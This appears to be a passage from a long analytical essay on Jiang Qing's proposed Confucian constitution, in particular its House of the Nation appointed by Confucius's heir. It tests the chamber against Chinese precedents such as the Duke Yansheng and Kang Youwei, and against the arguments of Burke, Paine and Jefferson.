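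Wang reports that Jiang's draft gives the power of appointment to the "Duke Yansheng", an abolished title that Jiang was either reviving or using loosely for the senior heir. The draft would also make Kung, a resident of Taiwan, the head of state in Beijing. This is consistent with Beijing's view that Taiwan is part of China, and mainland institutions already honour Kung. The Confucius Museum made him its chief honorary director in December 2023, according to chinakongzi.cn's *Kong Chuichang Appointed Chief Honorary Director of Confucius Museum* (2023). That is some evidence of respect, but little evidence that Beijing would let him appoint legislators.

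Bell likes the idea of a symbolic monarch but worries that the direct heir might lack the talent or virtue for the work. He suggests drawing a group of Confucius's descendants at random from the several thousand in Qufu and choosing the best of them. He thinks Jiang could accept this, because the five conditions are based more on political considerations than on deep principle.

Jiang would still lose something by agreeing, because direct descent identifies one person without anyone having to campaign or judge candidates. A choice on merit would require judges and bring back the competition that Jiang's conditions are meant to prevent. Bell's proposal makes better sense if the monarch chooses legislators, since that requires judgment. An heir of ordinary ability would do if the monarch only signed treaties and handed out medals.

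### A bill to restrict religious freedom

Jiang's only example of how the house would work is the scholars' bill to restrict religious freedom, which he expects the other two chambers to defeat. He uses it to distinguish his plan from Iran's constitution, under which a Guardian Council of clerics and jurists can reject the elected assembly's bills. Jiang argues that the assembly cannot restrain the council because the sacred is the only source of legitimacy in Iran, whereas his scholars would face two other chambers with legitimacy of their own.

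Suppose the scholars pass a bill that makes it harder to build mosques. A bill needs the support of two chambers, so this one becomes law if the elected House of the People also passes it, perhaps because most voters are not Muslims and some are hostile to them. Even a unanimous vote against it in the House of the Nation would not stop it. The religious members can therefore protect a minority from the scholars only when the elected majority also sides with that minority.

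Suppose the elected house rejects the bill and the House of the Nation has to decide. If each of the fourteen kinds of member had the same number of seats, the representatives of the five religions would hold a little over a third. They would need votes from the descendants, professors and retired officials to reach a majority, and the five religions might not vote together. A bill against mosques threatens Muslims directly, and Christians may see that their churches could be next. But a bill against foreign missionaries might appeal to a Daoist. All five groups would also owe their seats to the heir of Confucius, an arrangement that Bell wants to change.

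A petition that Jiang signed makes his prediction less certain. It opposed a plan to build a church in Qufu that would have towered over the Confucian temple. If the House of Ru turned that petition into a bill limiting the height of churches near Confucian sites, the House of the Nation might well approve it. The dispute would concern the home town of the family of Confucius, whose heir would lead the house, and the descendants of other sages would probably sympathise with him. Jiang could answer that such a bill protects a historic place and leaves Christians free to worship. Many Christians would still call it a restriction on religion, and the heir would have chosen the members who decided between these views.

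A restriction would also be easier to pass than to repeal, because the scholars could veto the repeal. Jiang's comparison with Iran weakens his case here, because since 1989 Iran's constitution has had a separate body, the Expediency Council, that can settle disputes over bills between the Guardian Council and the assembly. In Jiang's plan, a serious conflict would go to the Academy, whose members are Confucian scholars like those who cast the veto.

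### What the plan leaves open

Wang considers the three-chamber parliament one of the more developed parts of Jiang's constitution, but neither his summary nor Bell's gives the size of the House of the Nation or divides its seats among the fourteen kinds of member. China already has a body that seats people by category, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which only advises the government. Wang counted 2,237 members there, from 34 sectors. A legislature would need at least that much detail, because the balance between groups such as historians and descendants would change what kind of institution it was.

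The summaries don't give a term of office either, and the heir's real power depends on it. If members served for life, they could defy the heir once seated, and a new heir would inherit a house chosen by a predecessor. If they served short terms that the heir could renew, they would have reason to vote as the heir wished. The heir's own tenure is uncertain too. The Academy's power to recall leaders presumably extends to him, since he heads a chamber. But if the Academy removed him, he or his child would still be the one who met the five conditions.

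Succession also needs rules. In Taiwan the office of Sacrificial Official passes down the male line, and since 2009 a woman has been able to inherit it if there is no male heir. Anyone drafting a Chinese constitution would have to decide whether to copy that rule, and who would appoint members of the house if the heir were a young child or did not want the job.

It is also unclear whether members would have to pass an examination. Bell reports that the Academy would set examinations to ensure that people in all state institutions were fit to govern. If "all" includes the House of the Nation, an imam or a descendant of the Song emperors would have to satisfy Confucian examiners to take a seat. That might keep out some incompetent descendants, but it would also give the scholars influence over a chamber meant to restrain them. If the house is exempt, its members would need only the heir's approval.

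Proof of descent may be the hardest matter to settle. The Kong family has its genealogies, but most families that claim a sage or an emperor have weaker records, and some people would invent an ancestor to get into parliament. Even honest claims would be too numerous. Thirty generations back, roughly the time of the Song dynasty, everybody's family tree has more than a billion places. That is more than the number of people then alive, so the same ancestors must fill many of the places. A Song emperor who has any living descendants probably has an enormous number of them. Jiang could narrow the field by counting only the male line, or only eldest sons, but he would then need to explain why an emperor's history passes through sons and not daughters. If he counted every line, much of China might qualify, and the descent requirement would do little to limit whom the heir of Confucius could choose.

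## Does a chamber of descendants have precedents in Chinese history?

Much of Jiang's plan has precedents in Chinese history. The House of Ru would choose its members much as the empire once chose officials. Bell explains that the Academy develops an idea of Huang Zongxi, a seventeenth-century scholar who wanted a body of scholar-officials that could question the emperor and judge his policies. Huang's proposal was so radical that it circulated privately for more than 250 years. A precedent for the House of the Nation is harder to find. For nearly three thousand years Chinese rulers honoured the descendants of kings and sages with land, titles and sacrifices to perform, but almost never gave them a say in making laws.

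### Guests of the new dynasty

According to Wikipedia's *Head of the former Chinese imperial clan*, after the Zhou overthrew the Shang in the eleventh century BC, they gave the state of Song to Weizi Qi, a brother of the last Shang king, and gave domains to descendants of the legendary Yellow Emperor and the sage king Yao. These families could then continue the sacrifices to their ancestors. The dukes of Song also governed a state with its own army until the neighbouring state of Qi conquered it in 286 BC.

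Han scholars of the *Gongyang* school turned the custom into a doctrine, *tong santong* (通三统), or "linking the three lines", meaning the reigning dynasty and the two before it. They held that a new king should give the heirs of each earlier dynasty a domain where they keep their own calendar, court colours, rites and music, and should receive them at his court as guests rather than subjects. He Xiu, a commentator of the later Han, found the doctrine in the *Annals*, which puts the word "king" before the second and third months of the year as well as the first. He explained that the Shang had begun their year in the second of these months and the Xia in the third.

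This doctrine is probably the best support for Jiang's plan in the tradition he prefers. A king who follows it honors earlier rulers and gives their descendants a public role. But the Han scholars also used it to teach that dynasties end. The compilers of the *Baihu tong* explained that a king preserves the two earlier houses to show that all under heaven does not belong to one family. The Shang heir reminded his Zhou host that heaven had taken power from one dynasty and could do so again. Jiang wants descendants in parliament as a sign of continuity, but the descendants in the old system were guests because their families had lost the throne.

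The guests had no authority outside their domains either. A duke of Song could use Shang ritual in Song, but he had no vote on Zhou law. In later centuries the domains shrank. In 113 BC Emperor Wu of the Han found a descendant of the Zhou kings, Ji Jia, and gave him a small fief to support sacrifices to them. The emperors of the Song dynasty took the throne from the Chai family and made its head a duke, and the Qing had a titled descendant of the Ming emperors perform sacrifices at the Ming tombs.

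The Republic did something similar in 1912, when the last Qing emperor, Puyi, abdicated. It let him keep his title, gave him an allowance and treated him with the ceremony due to a foreign monarch. According to Zou Xiaozhan (2023), in *共和為何迅速成為主流選擇* ("Why the republic quickly became the mainstream choice"), the northern negotiators wanted Puyi's descendants to inherit the title, but the southerners would let him keep it only for life, and the final terms followed the southern position.

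### Did the Han honour a Kong as heir of the Shang?

Confucius's family traced itself to the rulers of Song, and through them to the Shang kings. Citing Jiang's book among other sources, *Descendant of the Sage in China* (Marschik, 2017) counts more than 3,000 years of direct male descent. Jiang requires his monarch to come from a political lineage, and descent from the Shang kings would meet that condition more simply than the theory that Confucius was an uncrowned king.

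The Han court once recognized a descendant of Confucius as heir to the Shang. According to the *Book of Han*, the official history of the Han dynasty, Emperor Cheng looked for an heir in 8 BC and chose Kong Ji, whom he made a marquis and, a month later, a duke. The emperor had no son, and a former official named Mei Fu had argued that a ruler who preserved other families' lines would secure his own.

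The details are less helpful to Jiang. Under the previous emperor, the minister Kuang Heng had proposed honouring the Kongs because nobody could trace the senior Shang line any more. Mei Fu admitted that the Kongs did not belong to that line. The court chose them largely because they descended from Confucius. It accepted a junior branch, while Jiang insists on clear proof of a direct line.

The honour was also separate from the one that led to the dukedom. The court already supported another family member's sacrifices to Confucius himself, and the later dukes took over that duty rather than the sacrifices to the Shang.

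### How a ritual office became a power in Shandong

In 1055 Emperor Renzong of the Song made Kong Zongyuan, a forty-sixth-generation descendant of Confucius, the first Duke Yansheng, or "duke for perpetuating the sage". Earlier emperors had occasionally rewarded individual descendants, but this title was hereditary. Christopher Agnew's history *The Kongs of Qufu* (2019) traces it to a reform that aimed to curb the duke's political power by confining him to ritual, which did not work for long. The founder of the Ming tried again three centuries later, but he let the duke recommend relatives for the post of county magistrate, and until 1756 the magistrate of Qufu was always a Kong.

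Emperors gave the dukes tax-exempt "sacrificial fields" to fund the sacrifices, along with servant households and freedom from labour service. The land made the dukes rich. Under the Ming their estates spread across western Shandong, where merchants could ship the produce along the Grand Canal. Their wealth brought them connections at court, and in 1511 the duke managed to have the magistrate's office moved from about five kilometres away to inside a new city wall centred on the temple of Confucius.

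Land that individual Kongs owned was tax-exempt too, so as they acquired more of it, their neighbours had to make up the lost taxes and labour. Outsiders rented Kong land and used its status to avoid taxes on their own land. Magistrates in the surrounding counties fought the dukes over markets, taxes, conscript labour and the right to judge disputes. In 1756 the Qing ended the family's hold on the Qufu magistracy and began appointing ordinary career officials instead.

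The surviving evidence may make the dukes look more like landlords than they were. Julia Murray, who reviewed Agnew's book and has worked in the family archive, notes that Marxist editors in the 1980s favoured documents about land and labour. Still, the dukes' power over their neighbours is well attested. It grew out of an office that the Song had created for ritual, which began with much less power than Jiang's monarch would have at the start.

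### Three dukes at once

Jiang favours the Kongs partly because everyone is supposed to know who the heir is. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, who the heir was depended on which army held Qufu. When the Jin dynasty conquered north China in 1127, Duke Kong Duanyou sided with the Song and fled south, where the Song court later resumed the sacrifices at Quzhou, in Zhejiang. The Jin recognised his brother Duancao as duke in Qufu. In 1225, while the Jin duke, Kong Yuancuo, was away at the capital, Song troops briefly invaded and installed another duke in Qufu. Three men now claimed the title in three places. The Mongols endorsed the new duke in Qufu a year later. Yuancuo eventually won his title back, and supported his case by compiling a huge family history that left out the Quzhou branch.

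The line that Jiang would put at the head of the state dates from 1316, when Kong Sihui took the dukedom from a rival. According to Agnew, Sihui fabricated an ancestor to make his own branch senior and published the new genealogy carved in stone. Every duke from the fifty-fourth generation to the seventy-seventh, the last, came from his line, as does the present heir, Kung Tsui-chang. Kung may well be a descendant of Confucius, but his status as *the* direct heir is much less certain, because the winners of the family's disputes wrote many of its records.

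They also rewrote its stories. In a genealogy from the late Northern Song, Kong Renyu, the tenth-century ancestor of all later recognised Kongs, is a grown man guarding Confucius's tomb. In Sihui's version he is a baby whose mother hides him from Kong Mo, a villain trying to kill every true descendant. The story of Kong Mo let Sihui hint that the duke he had deposed came from a servant's family rather than Confucius's.

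Jiang could reply that most old royal houses have a usurper among their ancestors, and that seven centuries of acceptance have made Kung's line legitimate. That is a reasonable defence of Kung's position, but it bases his claim on acceptance, and Jiang wanted a head of state whose claim came from descent.

### Service to every dynasty

When a duke accepted a new dynasty and continued the sacrifices, he helped persuade educated Chinese that the dynasty respected the Way of Confucius. The Manchus wanted that support when they conquered China in the seventeenth century. The duke needed them just as badly, because tenants backed by private militias had been refusing to pay rent, and Qing rule gave him back control of his estates.

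Jiang can take some encouragement from the fact that rulers who had won power by force still wanted approval from a man who stood for the past. But the approval usually followed the conquest. The Kong family served the Song, the Jin, the Mongols, the Ming and the Qing, and when Kong Duanyou stayed loyal to a losing side, the winners appointed his brother. Because almost any conqueror could obtain the family's endorsement, it was a poor guide to which of them had the right to rule.

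The family was also not free to interpret its own tradition. In 1784 the Qing exiled Kong Jifen to Xinjiang after he wrote a systematic guide to the Kongs' rites, in which his accusers saw criticism of the dynasty. Some dukes did see themselves as heirs to Confucius's teaching as well as his bloodline. Kong Yong (2020), in *"谱身"兼"谱道"* ("Recording the body and recording the Way"), finds this belief half-hidden in Qing genealogies and argues that it surfaced when political control loosened.

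After the Qing fell, Duke Kong Lingyi looked for another emperor to support. In 1915 Yuan Shikai, president of the new Republic, was planning to take the throne. Qiu Chenjiang (2015), in *宪法、国教与帝制* ("Constitution, national religion and monarchy"), quotes messages in which the duke urged Yuan to do so soon and accept heaven's mandate. Yuan reportedly remarked that if China wanted a single hereditary line, or something like the papacy, Kong Lingyi would make the most suitable emperor. Qiu treats the remark as insincere. Yuan gave up his monarchy in March 1916 and died that June. In 1917 the duke supported a general's brief attempt to restore Puyi.

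The duke's enthusiasm for Yuan's monarchy also hurt the reputation of other Confucians. The Confucian Religious Society, which campaigned to make Confucianism the state religion, had not petitioned for the monarchy, but people suspected it anyway because of its close ties to the duke. In 1919 a writer in a Beijing weekly joked that Confucius's own descendant had proved the link between Confucianism and imperial restoration.

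When the Republic replaced the dukedom in 1935, the last duke, Kong Decheng, became the first Sacrificial Official, the office that Kung now holds. Kong Decheng later moved to Taiwan and kept serving the state. Marschik describes him performing sacrifices in South Vietnam while Chiang Kai-shek and President Ngo Dinh Diem discussed an anti-Communist bloc of Confucian countries. The office had cabinet rank and a salary until 2008.

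Kong Decheng also came closer to legislative power than the dukes had. He sat in the National Assembly, which could amend the constitution and elect or recall the president, and he later headed the Examination Yuan, the branch of government that manages the civil service. His name probably helped him, but neither post came with his hereditary office.

### Kang Youwei's wooden idol

Jiang's wish to make the heir of Confucius head of state has a precedent. Kang Youwei, a leading reformer of the late Qing whom Jiang counts among his predecessors, proposed the same thing after revolution broke out at Wuchang in October 1911. Kang had long supported constitutional monarchy and feared that a republic would bring civil war. He therefore offered the revolutionaries a "republic with a nominal monarch" (*xujun gonghe*, 虚君共和). He argued that what mattered most was that the state belong to the public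 and that parliament hold power. By that test, Britain was already a republic with a king. Kang chose the label partly to suit the moment, since he had first defended constitutional monarchy under its usual name and changed the term as he revised his drafts.

As Zou summarises the plan, the monarch would be a "wooden idol" with no power. Kang pointed out that Norway, Belgium, Greece, Bulgaria and Romania had all found kings, sometimes foreign ones, and paid them well to do nothing. He thought this was worth the expense because, if nobody could compete for the highest place, ambitious politicians would use speeches and newspapers to compete for the premiership instead of fighting over the presidency. The monarch would also keep some mystery at the top of the state, like a god in a temple, and could calm a party quarrel that threatened to split the country.

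Kang would have been happy to keep the Qing emperor in this role, and offered the duke as an alternative for people who would not accept a Manchu. His pupil Liang Qichao had three doubts about the duke. First, the plan would work only if the Qing abdicated in time, and without disorder that might bring in foreign armies. Second, since Kang regarded Confucius as the founder of a religion, a king from the Kong family might look like a merger of religion and government and alarm people of other faiths. Third, the Mongols, Tibetans and Muslims of the borderlands had given their allegiance to the Qing house, so they might leave if a Kong replaced it.

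Hardly anyone took up Kang's idea. One of his followers called it wrong-headed and out of touch, and a friend in Beijing told Liang that nobody in the capital still talked about a nominal monarch. In London, The Spectator (1911) found some merit in a proposal to keep the Manchu emperor as a ceremonial head, but thought republican feeling was too strong even for that.

Jiang keeps Kang's candidate and much of his argument. Both men want people to revere someone who does not govern. But Jiang's monarch would choose legislators, so Jiang cannot say, as Kang could, that the monarch's character makes no difference to the people.

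Jiang also gives up Kang's best argument, that a nominal monarch helps to keep the peace because his position is not worth fighting for. If he chose the members of one of three chambers, politicians would have good reason to court him, and those he passed over would have good reason to look for a rival heir in Quzhou. Liang's first doubt no longer mattered once the Qing abdicated, but his worries about other faiths and the borderlands still apply, since even the Muslims and Tibetan Buddhists in Jiang's house would need the approval of Confucius's heir.

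### Rites and votes

The nearest precedent for the House of the Nation in Chinese history is the Qing dynasty's Advisory Council (*Zizhengyuan*, 资政院), a national assembly that opened in 1910. The throne filled 100 of its 200 seats. Forty-eight of those were for princes, other nobles and members of the imperial clan, and the rest were for officials, eminent scholars and the largest taxpayers. The Council is an awkward precedent for Jiang because its designers drew on Japan's House of Peers, which the Japanese had modelled on European upper houses. It was also short-lived. In November 1911, as provinces broke away from the dynasty, the court issued nineteen constitutional articles that barred members of the imperial family from serving in the government.

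Before that, Chinese governments mostly honoured descendants with rites, and descent is a sensible qualification for performing them. Custom sets the date, words and offerings of a sacrifice, and the descendant has to be the right person and perform it properly. Legislators, however, have to judge questions their ancestors never faced, such as pensions or nuclear power, and while the heir of Confucius may have sound views on these, his ancestry would not be the reason.

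Governments can also share ritual honours more easily than power. In 1935 the Republic gave the head of the southern branch in Quzhou the same title as Kong Decheng, which put the two branches on an equal footing for the first time since the thirteenth century. Both men could sacrifice to Confucius, but they could not both have been head of state. If both had had the right to appoint the House of the Nation, somebody would have had to decide between them, and the false ancestor of 1316 would have become a constitutional question.

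The descendants' votes would also shape laws that bind people with no obligation to their ancestors. A Muslim in Xinjiang can ignore a sacrifice in Qufu, but not a law that the House of the Nation has helped to pass. This is a difference of degree, since the Kongs' neighbours paid for the family's honours through their taxes. But the Qing could take the Qufu magistracy away from the Kongs and let the sacrifices continue. If members of Jiang's house abused their votes, they could still vote on any law to take those votes away.

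Jiang might answer that the dukes were compliant because they owed their land and titles to the court, and that a constitution would let their successor say no. That is possible, but no duke on record defied a conqueror and kept Qufu. Jiang also says that China needs new institutions now that it no longer has an emperor. This is a fair defence of the House of Ru, which would adapt the old examinations to a parliament, but a weaker one of the House of the Nation. Its members would vote in the name of China's inheritance, although Chinese tradition gave the descendants of sages and kings no such vote.

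## How close is Jiang's argument to Edmund Burke's?

Jiang's chamber has few precedents in Chinese history, but his reasons for it resemble those of the British politician Edmund Burke (1729–1797). Burke sat in the House of Commons for nearly thirty years and sympathised with the American colonists, but textbooks call him the father of modern conservatism because of his later attack on the French Revolution. Jiang knows Burke's work, having helped translate a Chinese selection of his political writings that the Commercial Press published in Beijing in 2001. This does not show that he took his theory from Burke, since he bases it on the *Gongyang Commentary* and had called for Confucianism to replace Marxism twelve years earlier. But Burke gave some reasons for respecting the past that a reader can accept without being a Confucian.

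Burke wrote *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), a letter to a young Frenchman, partly to answer Richard Price, a minister who had preached in London that the English Revolution of 1688 established the people's right to choose their rulers, to dismiss them for misconduct and to frame a government for themselves. Burke denied all three rights. He said the English of 1688 had wanted to keep what they had inherited, and that the very idea of making a new government filled them with "disgust and horror".

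### An estate that nobody may sell

Burke compared English liberties to an entailed estate. An entail kept land in a family by letting each holder live on it and profit from it, but not sell it or leave it to an outsider. Burke argued that the living are likewise only "life-renters" of their country's institutions, who may improve them but not wreck them. He also called the state a partnership in science, art and virtue. Because no single generation can achieve its aims, the partnership includes the dead and the unborn as well as the living.

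Jiang's claim that the state belongs to all generations is nearly the same as Burke's, but Burke adds a practical reason that does not depend on filial piety. He argues that if each generation could replace the whole order at will, nobody would bother to study the law, parents would not know what to educate their children for, and people would be little better than "the flies of a summer". But this argument applies to upheaval under any tolerable constitution, so it gives the Chinese reason to be wary of Jiang's plan as well as to regret the revolutions of the last century.

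Burke could also say what the English had inherited. In the Petition of Right of 1628, Parliament told Charles I that its liberties were an inheritance from its forefathers, and the Declaration of Right of 1689 called them ancient. Burke admitted that the lawyers who traced these liberties back beyond Magna Carta might have got some of the history wrong. He thought their mistakes helped his case, because they showed how strongly the English wanted their rights to be old. Jiang could say something similar about the false ancestor in the Kong genealogy. But English liberties were useful to the people who had them, whatever their true age, and a monarch who qualifies by ancestry alone can't be defended that way if the ancestry is wrong.

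Burke counted the liberties of ordinary English subjects as an inheritance, along with the crown and the peerage. Jiang would have particular families represent what everyone has inherited. One sentence in the *Reflections* seems to call for a chamber like his: where decisions affect a long succession of generations, "that succession ought to be admitted into some share in ...". But Burke is explaining why reform should be slow. Legislators take a step, watch what happens and correct it, and over time more minds contribute than any one age could supply. On this account, earlier generations have already contributed, so nobody needs to represent them in parliament.

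### Long possession as a title

Burke borrowed another idea, prescription, from property law. Someone who holds land unchallenged for long enough becomes its owner, and the courts stop hearing older claims. Burke applied the idea to government in his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament* (1782), written to oppose William Pitt the Younger's motion for an inquiry into how the Commons represented the country. Pitt had a reasonable complaint, because populous new towns elected nobody while decayed old boroughs elected two members each. Burke seems never to have delivered the speech. He had just introduced a reform bill of his own, and his friends probably did not want him to lose Pitt's support for it.

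In the draft, Burke says that the British constitution's "sole authority is, that it has existed time out of mind". He supports this appeal to age with a presumption that a system under which a nation has long flourished is probably better than an untried project. He also regards a long-lived constitution as a kind of choice, made by many generations as they fitted it to their habits. He thinks an individual is foolish, and so is a crowd acting in haste, but "the species is wise" when it has time. He tells anyone who still thinks the constitution is bad to look at its effects, which he takes to be five hundred years of growing liberty and prosperity.

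The presumption in favor of long-established institutions can mislead. Burke argued that Birmingham, which had no members of Parliament, was as free and prosperous as Warwick, which had them. He feared that reformers would destroy the constitution by discrediting the Commons, but it survived when Parliament redistributed seats in 1832.

Jiang's legitimacy of earth sounds like Burke's prescription, but Burke asks whether an institution has lasted and worked, while Jiang asks whether it belongs to the country's own culture as he understands that culture. The House of the Nation might pass Jiang's test, but it has never existed, so it has no record to judge by Burke's. Burke also says that no legislator made the British constitution and nobody built it on a theory. He thinks it preposterous for scholars to draw a theory from a government and then accuse the government of departing from that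 theory. Jiang comes close to this when he takes a theory of kingship from Han scholars and finds that every dynasty since the Zhou has fallen short of it.

Burke's legal education may have influenced how he thought. Feng Keli (2015), in *柏克保守主义思想的法学来源* ("The legal sources of Burke's conservative thought"), traces his view of history to the common law, which he studied in London for two years from 1750 without finishing. Common lawyers work from cases that settled real disputes, while *Gongyang* scholars work mainly from the wording of a chronicle, although Han judges sometimes cited that chronicle in court.

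### Prejudice and heaven

Burke uses "prejudice" to mean an opinion that people hold before they have examined the reasons for it. He defends prejudice because he suspects that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, and would rather people drew on what nations have learned over centuries. He thinks a prejudice may preserve the results of experience that nobody now remembers. He also thinks it lets people act at once in an emergency, when someone who had to reason everything out would hesitate, and turns good conduct into a habit.

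A Confucian could use nearly all of this to defend ritual, which children learn long before they can explain it. Jiang might also say that the officials who abolished the civil service examinations in 1905 could not have known everything the examinations did for the country. But he rests more of his case on what scholars take heaven to require, and he trusts those scholars enough to give them a veto. Burke's warning against trusting anyone's judgement too far applies to Confucian scholars as much as to French philosophers.

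Burke's theory was not purely secular either. He thought religion consecrated the state, and he placed every country's constitution under a higher law that no human will could change. Like Jiang, he denied that the people's will decides what is right. He called a perfect democracy "the most shameless thing in the world", because each citizen bears so little of the blame for what they all do, and they mistake their own approval for proof that they are right. Jiang has a similar fear, and Bell gives racism, imperialism and fascism as examples of what voters might endorse. Burke and Jiang both want an official religion or moral teaching to remind the powerful that they answer to something above them.

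Burke and Jiang could not assume the same things about their compatriots, however. Burke claimed that ninety-nine in a hundred English people would prefer a religion crusted over with superstition to having none. The number was a guess, but the established church he was defending already had a place in most people's lives, and he called it the first of the nation's prejudices. Official Confucianism isn't yet a prejudice in this sense, because Jiang's constitution first requires a revival that hasn't happened.

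A prejudice may also preserve the experience of only some people, since some customs last because the people they hurt have no power to change them. Burke praised thinkers who look for the hidden wisdom in old opinions and said that they "seldom fail" to find it. That should have worried him, because a clever person could find wisdom even in a harmful custom such as foot-binding.

### What is left to repair?

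Burke defended institutions that people were still using, whereas Jiang, according to Bell, has revived political Confucianism after a break of nearly a century. Jiang told First Things that nobody could practise the ancient code of rites unchanged after such dramatic transformations, so he is writing a new one. Any experience the old institutions preserved came from an agrarian empire, and nobody on the mainland has governed through them since that empire fell.

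Burke's advice to the French is the best answer to this objection. The Estates-General, the assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, did not meet between 1615 and 1789. Yet Burke told the French that their old privileges, "though discontinued, were not lost to memory". He compared their old constitution to a noble castle that they could have rebuilt, since its foundations and some of its walls survived. If their recent ancestors did not impress them, he said, they could have claimed their rights from earlier ones. Burke therefore thought a people could still use an inheritance after a gap of 174 years, and the gap in Jiang's case is shorter.

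But rebuilding requires an earlier institution to work from. The French estates had once met and voted, and records of how they did it survived. The House of the Nation has no comparable foundation, though the House of Ru has one in the old examinations.

Burke also suggested that if the French could no longer make out their old constitution, they should have looked to Britain, where the old common law of Europe survived. Jiang would like this suggestion less, but it doesn't imply that China should copy Britain, because Burke was recommending a neighbour with a shared legal ancestry. The closer parallel for China is Taiwan, where the 1946 constitution's branches for examinations and supervision still operate alongside elections. According to Bell, Jiang cites Taiwan's "chaotic" experience of democracy as a reason not to follow its example.

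Chinese writers were arguing about Burke before Jiang's translation appeared. Chinese scholars took an interest in him from the 1990s, as Yi Yan notes in *重讀柏克的《法國大革命的反思》* ("Rereading Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*"), an essay from later in that decade. Gan Yang (1997), in *反民主的自由主義還是民主的自由主義？* ("Anti-democratic liberalism or democratic liberalism?"), complained that Chinese conservatives praised England's gradual change over France's revolution in order to belittle democracy in the name of liberalism. The historian Xiao Gongqin (1997) replied in *當代中國新保守主義的思想淵源* ("The intellectual origins of neo-conservatism in contemporary China") that Gan had confused Burke with Joseph de Maistre, a reactionary who wanted to preserve the old order. Xiao said that Burke accepted change and objected only to rebuilding society from abstract first principles.

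Burke was already condemning the French Revolution in 1790, so Xiao is wrong to add that he sympathised with it until the Jacobins ruled. Xiao's other point is harder for Jiang to answer. Burke could favour gradual change because the English tradition was still alive, and the settlement of 1688 had already adapted it to constitutional monarchy. Jiang fits neither of Xiao's types. He does not want the old monarchy back, as a follower of Maistre would, but he would rebuild the state from first principles, even if they are old ones.

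### Does prescription favour the People's Republic?

The People's Republic has governed the mainland for 77 years, and most of its citizens have never lived under another government. Burke wrote that prescription "mellows into legality governments that were violent in their commencement". He refused to extend this to the French National Assembly, partly because it had been in power for barely a year, but he did not say how long a government must last to qualify. If 77 years is enough, or soon will be, a Chinese follower of Burke should try to repair the National People's Congress, which first met in 1954, and should regard Jiang's proposal as the untried project.

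Jiang might answer that Confucian government lasted far longer. But prescription exists to stop people from reviving old claims against a settled owner. A note to Burke's speech gives the example of a man with documents proving that someone else's great-great-grandfather cheated his own out of a property. After enough time, the documents no longer help him. Jiang's answer would put him in the same position as this man.

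He could do better by disputing the party's possession of power. Lawyers do not usually count holding land by force towards ownership, and a government that jails its challengers has not really held power unchallenged. However, this argument would also have disqualified most of the dynasties. He could also dispute the effects of the party's rule, because Burke's presumption favours systems under which a nation has flourished. Tens of millions died in the famine around 1960, and the Cultural Revolution followed. But China has grown far richer under the same party since 1978, so someone judging by effects would have to decide what caused the improvement.

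Yao Zhongqiu, who also writes as Qiufeng, argues that the core aim of Western conservatism, like that of China's ancient sages, is to keep to the inherited Way. He says conservatism appears in every country as an opponent of modern radicalism. In his view, Kang Youwei defended Confucianism by instinct, while Kang's pupil Liang Qichao was a deliberate conservative. Yao also finds an American *daotong* in the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel's argument that government should serve certain lasting values, which some institution must declare and guard.

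In Yao's account, Mao wanted to found a new Way, and the attack on the old one drove the country into disorder. From the late 1970s the party loosened its control, and private property, markets and village clans came back. Yao credits every good change since the 1980s to this return of tradition. If he is right, the People's Republic has flourished to the extent that it stopped applying its founding theory, and its success is evidence in favor of the inherited tradition.

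Yao overstates his case, because foreign trade and imported technology also made China richer, and private property is not peculiarly Chinese. But his account lets a conservative accept the present state as a working institution and still want to change it. He points out that the preamble to the 1982 constitution begins with China's long history before turning to ideology. He would build on that opening by naming the sages, from the ancient kings Yao and Shun to Confucius. Burke could have recognised this as a repair, though it would not produce a House of the Nation.

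Jiang's practical work is more Burkean than his proposed constitution. Bell reports that Jiang has compiled twelve volumes of Confucian classics for children, wants Communist Party schools to teach more of the classics, and would advise the present government if it asked him. These are small steps within existing institutions, and people can judge each by its results. The constitution would replace those institutions, and Jiang regards it as only an interim arrangement to prepare for the return of a sage king. Burke had no such final state in mind and expected repairs to go on indefinitely.

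Burke would have given Jiang's plan a hearing in one situation, when people have to make a new commonwealth and have no experience to consult. He says he will then listen to the learned argue about what promises to work. If China's present system collapsed, Jiang and his rivals would all be entitled to that hearing.

### Paine and Jefferson on the rights of the living

Thomas Paine, an English-born writer who had supported American independence, thought the dead had no share in government. In *The Rights of Man* (1791), his reply to Burke, he attacked the declaration in which Parliament, after the Revolution of 1688, submitted itself and its "heirs and posterities" for ever to William and Mary. Burke had cited it to show that the English had given up any right to choose their rulers. Paine accepted that Parliament could act for the people who had delegated power to it, but argued that later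 generations had not delegated any. English law did not let parents control their children past the age of twenty-one, so he saw no ground for Parliament to control people forever. He argued that old laws remain in force only because the living have not repealed them, which he took as a sign of consent.

Thomas Jefferson had already gone further in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), a letter of 6 September, more than a year before Burke's book appeared. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Since the dead have no rights over the earth, he reasoned, they cannot leave it burdened with their debts. If Louis XV's generation had borrowed from Genoa and spent the money on food and drink, the next generation of French people would owe the Genoese nothing.

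Jefferson then worked out how long a generation's decisions could bind. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he imagined a society with 23,994 births a year and 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over twenty-one. Half of those adults would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded up to nineteen years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a debt or a law would be gone. He concluded that every constitution and every law expires after nineteen years, and that to enforce it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He explicitly applied the rule to hereditary offices and orders.

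Jefferson also considered the reply that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had expired. He rejected it because factions, bribery and constitutional checks get in the way of repeal. This is a strong objection to Jiang, whose scholars could veto a repeal that both other chambers wanted. Jiang's system would fail even Paine's more relaxed test, since people who have voted to repeal a law and been overruled have not consented to it.

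The nineteen-year rule has its own serious faults, which are the evils of constant change that Burke warned about. A country that borrowed to repel an invasion could not ask the children it had saved to help repay the debt, and nobody could rely on a law that was about to lapse. Generations also overlap, so someone who came of age a year after a constitution took effect would have to wait eighteen years for a say in the next one.

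Paine's principle is easier to defend, and Burke could have accepted part of it. If no generation owns the ones that follow, as Paine says, then the living should not ruin the country for the unborn. Burke and Paine still disagree about whether the dead have a claim on the living. Jiang's argument depends on Burke being right about this, because the unborn have no opinion about Confucianism and many of the living don't want it as a state doctrine.

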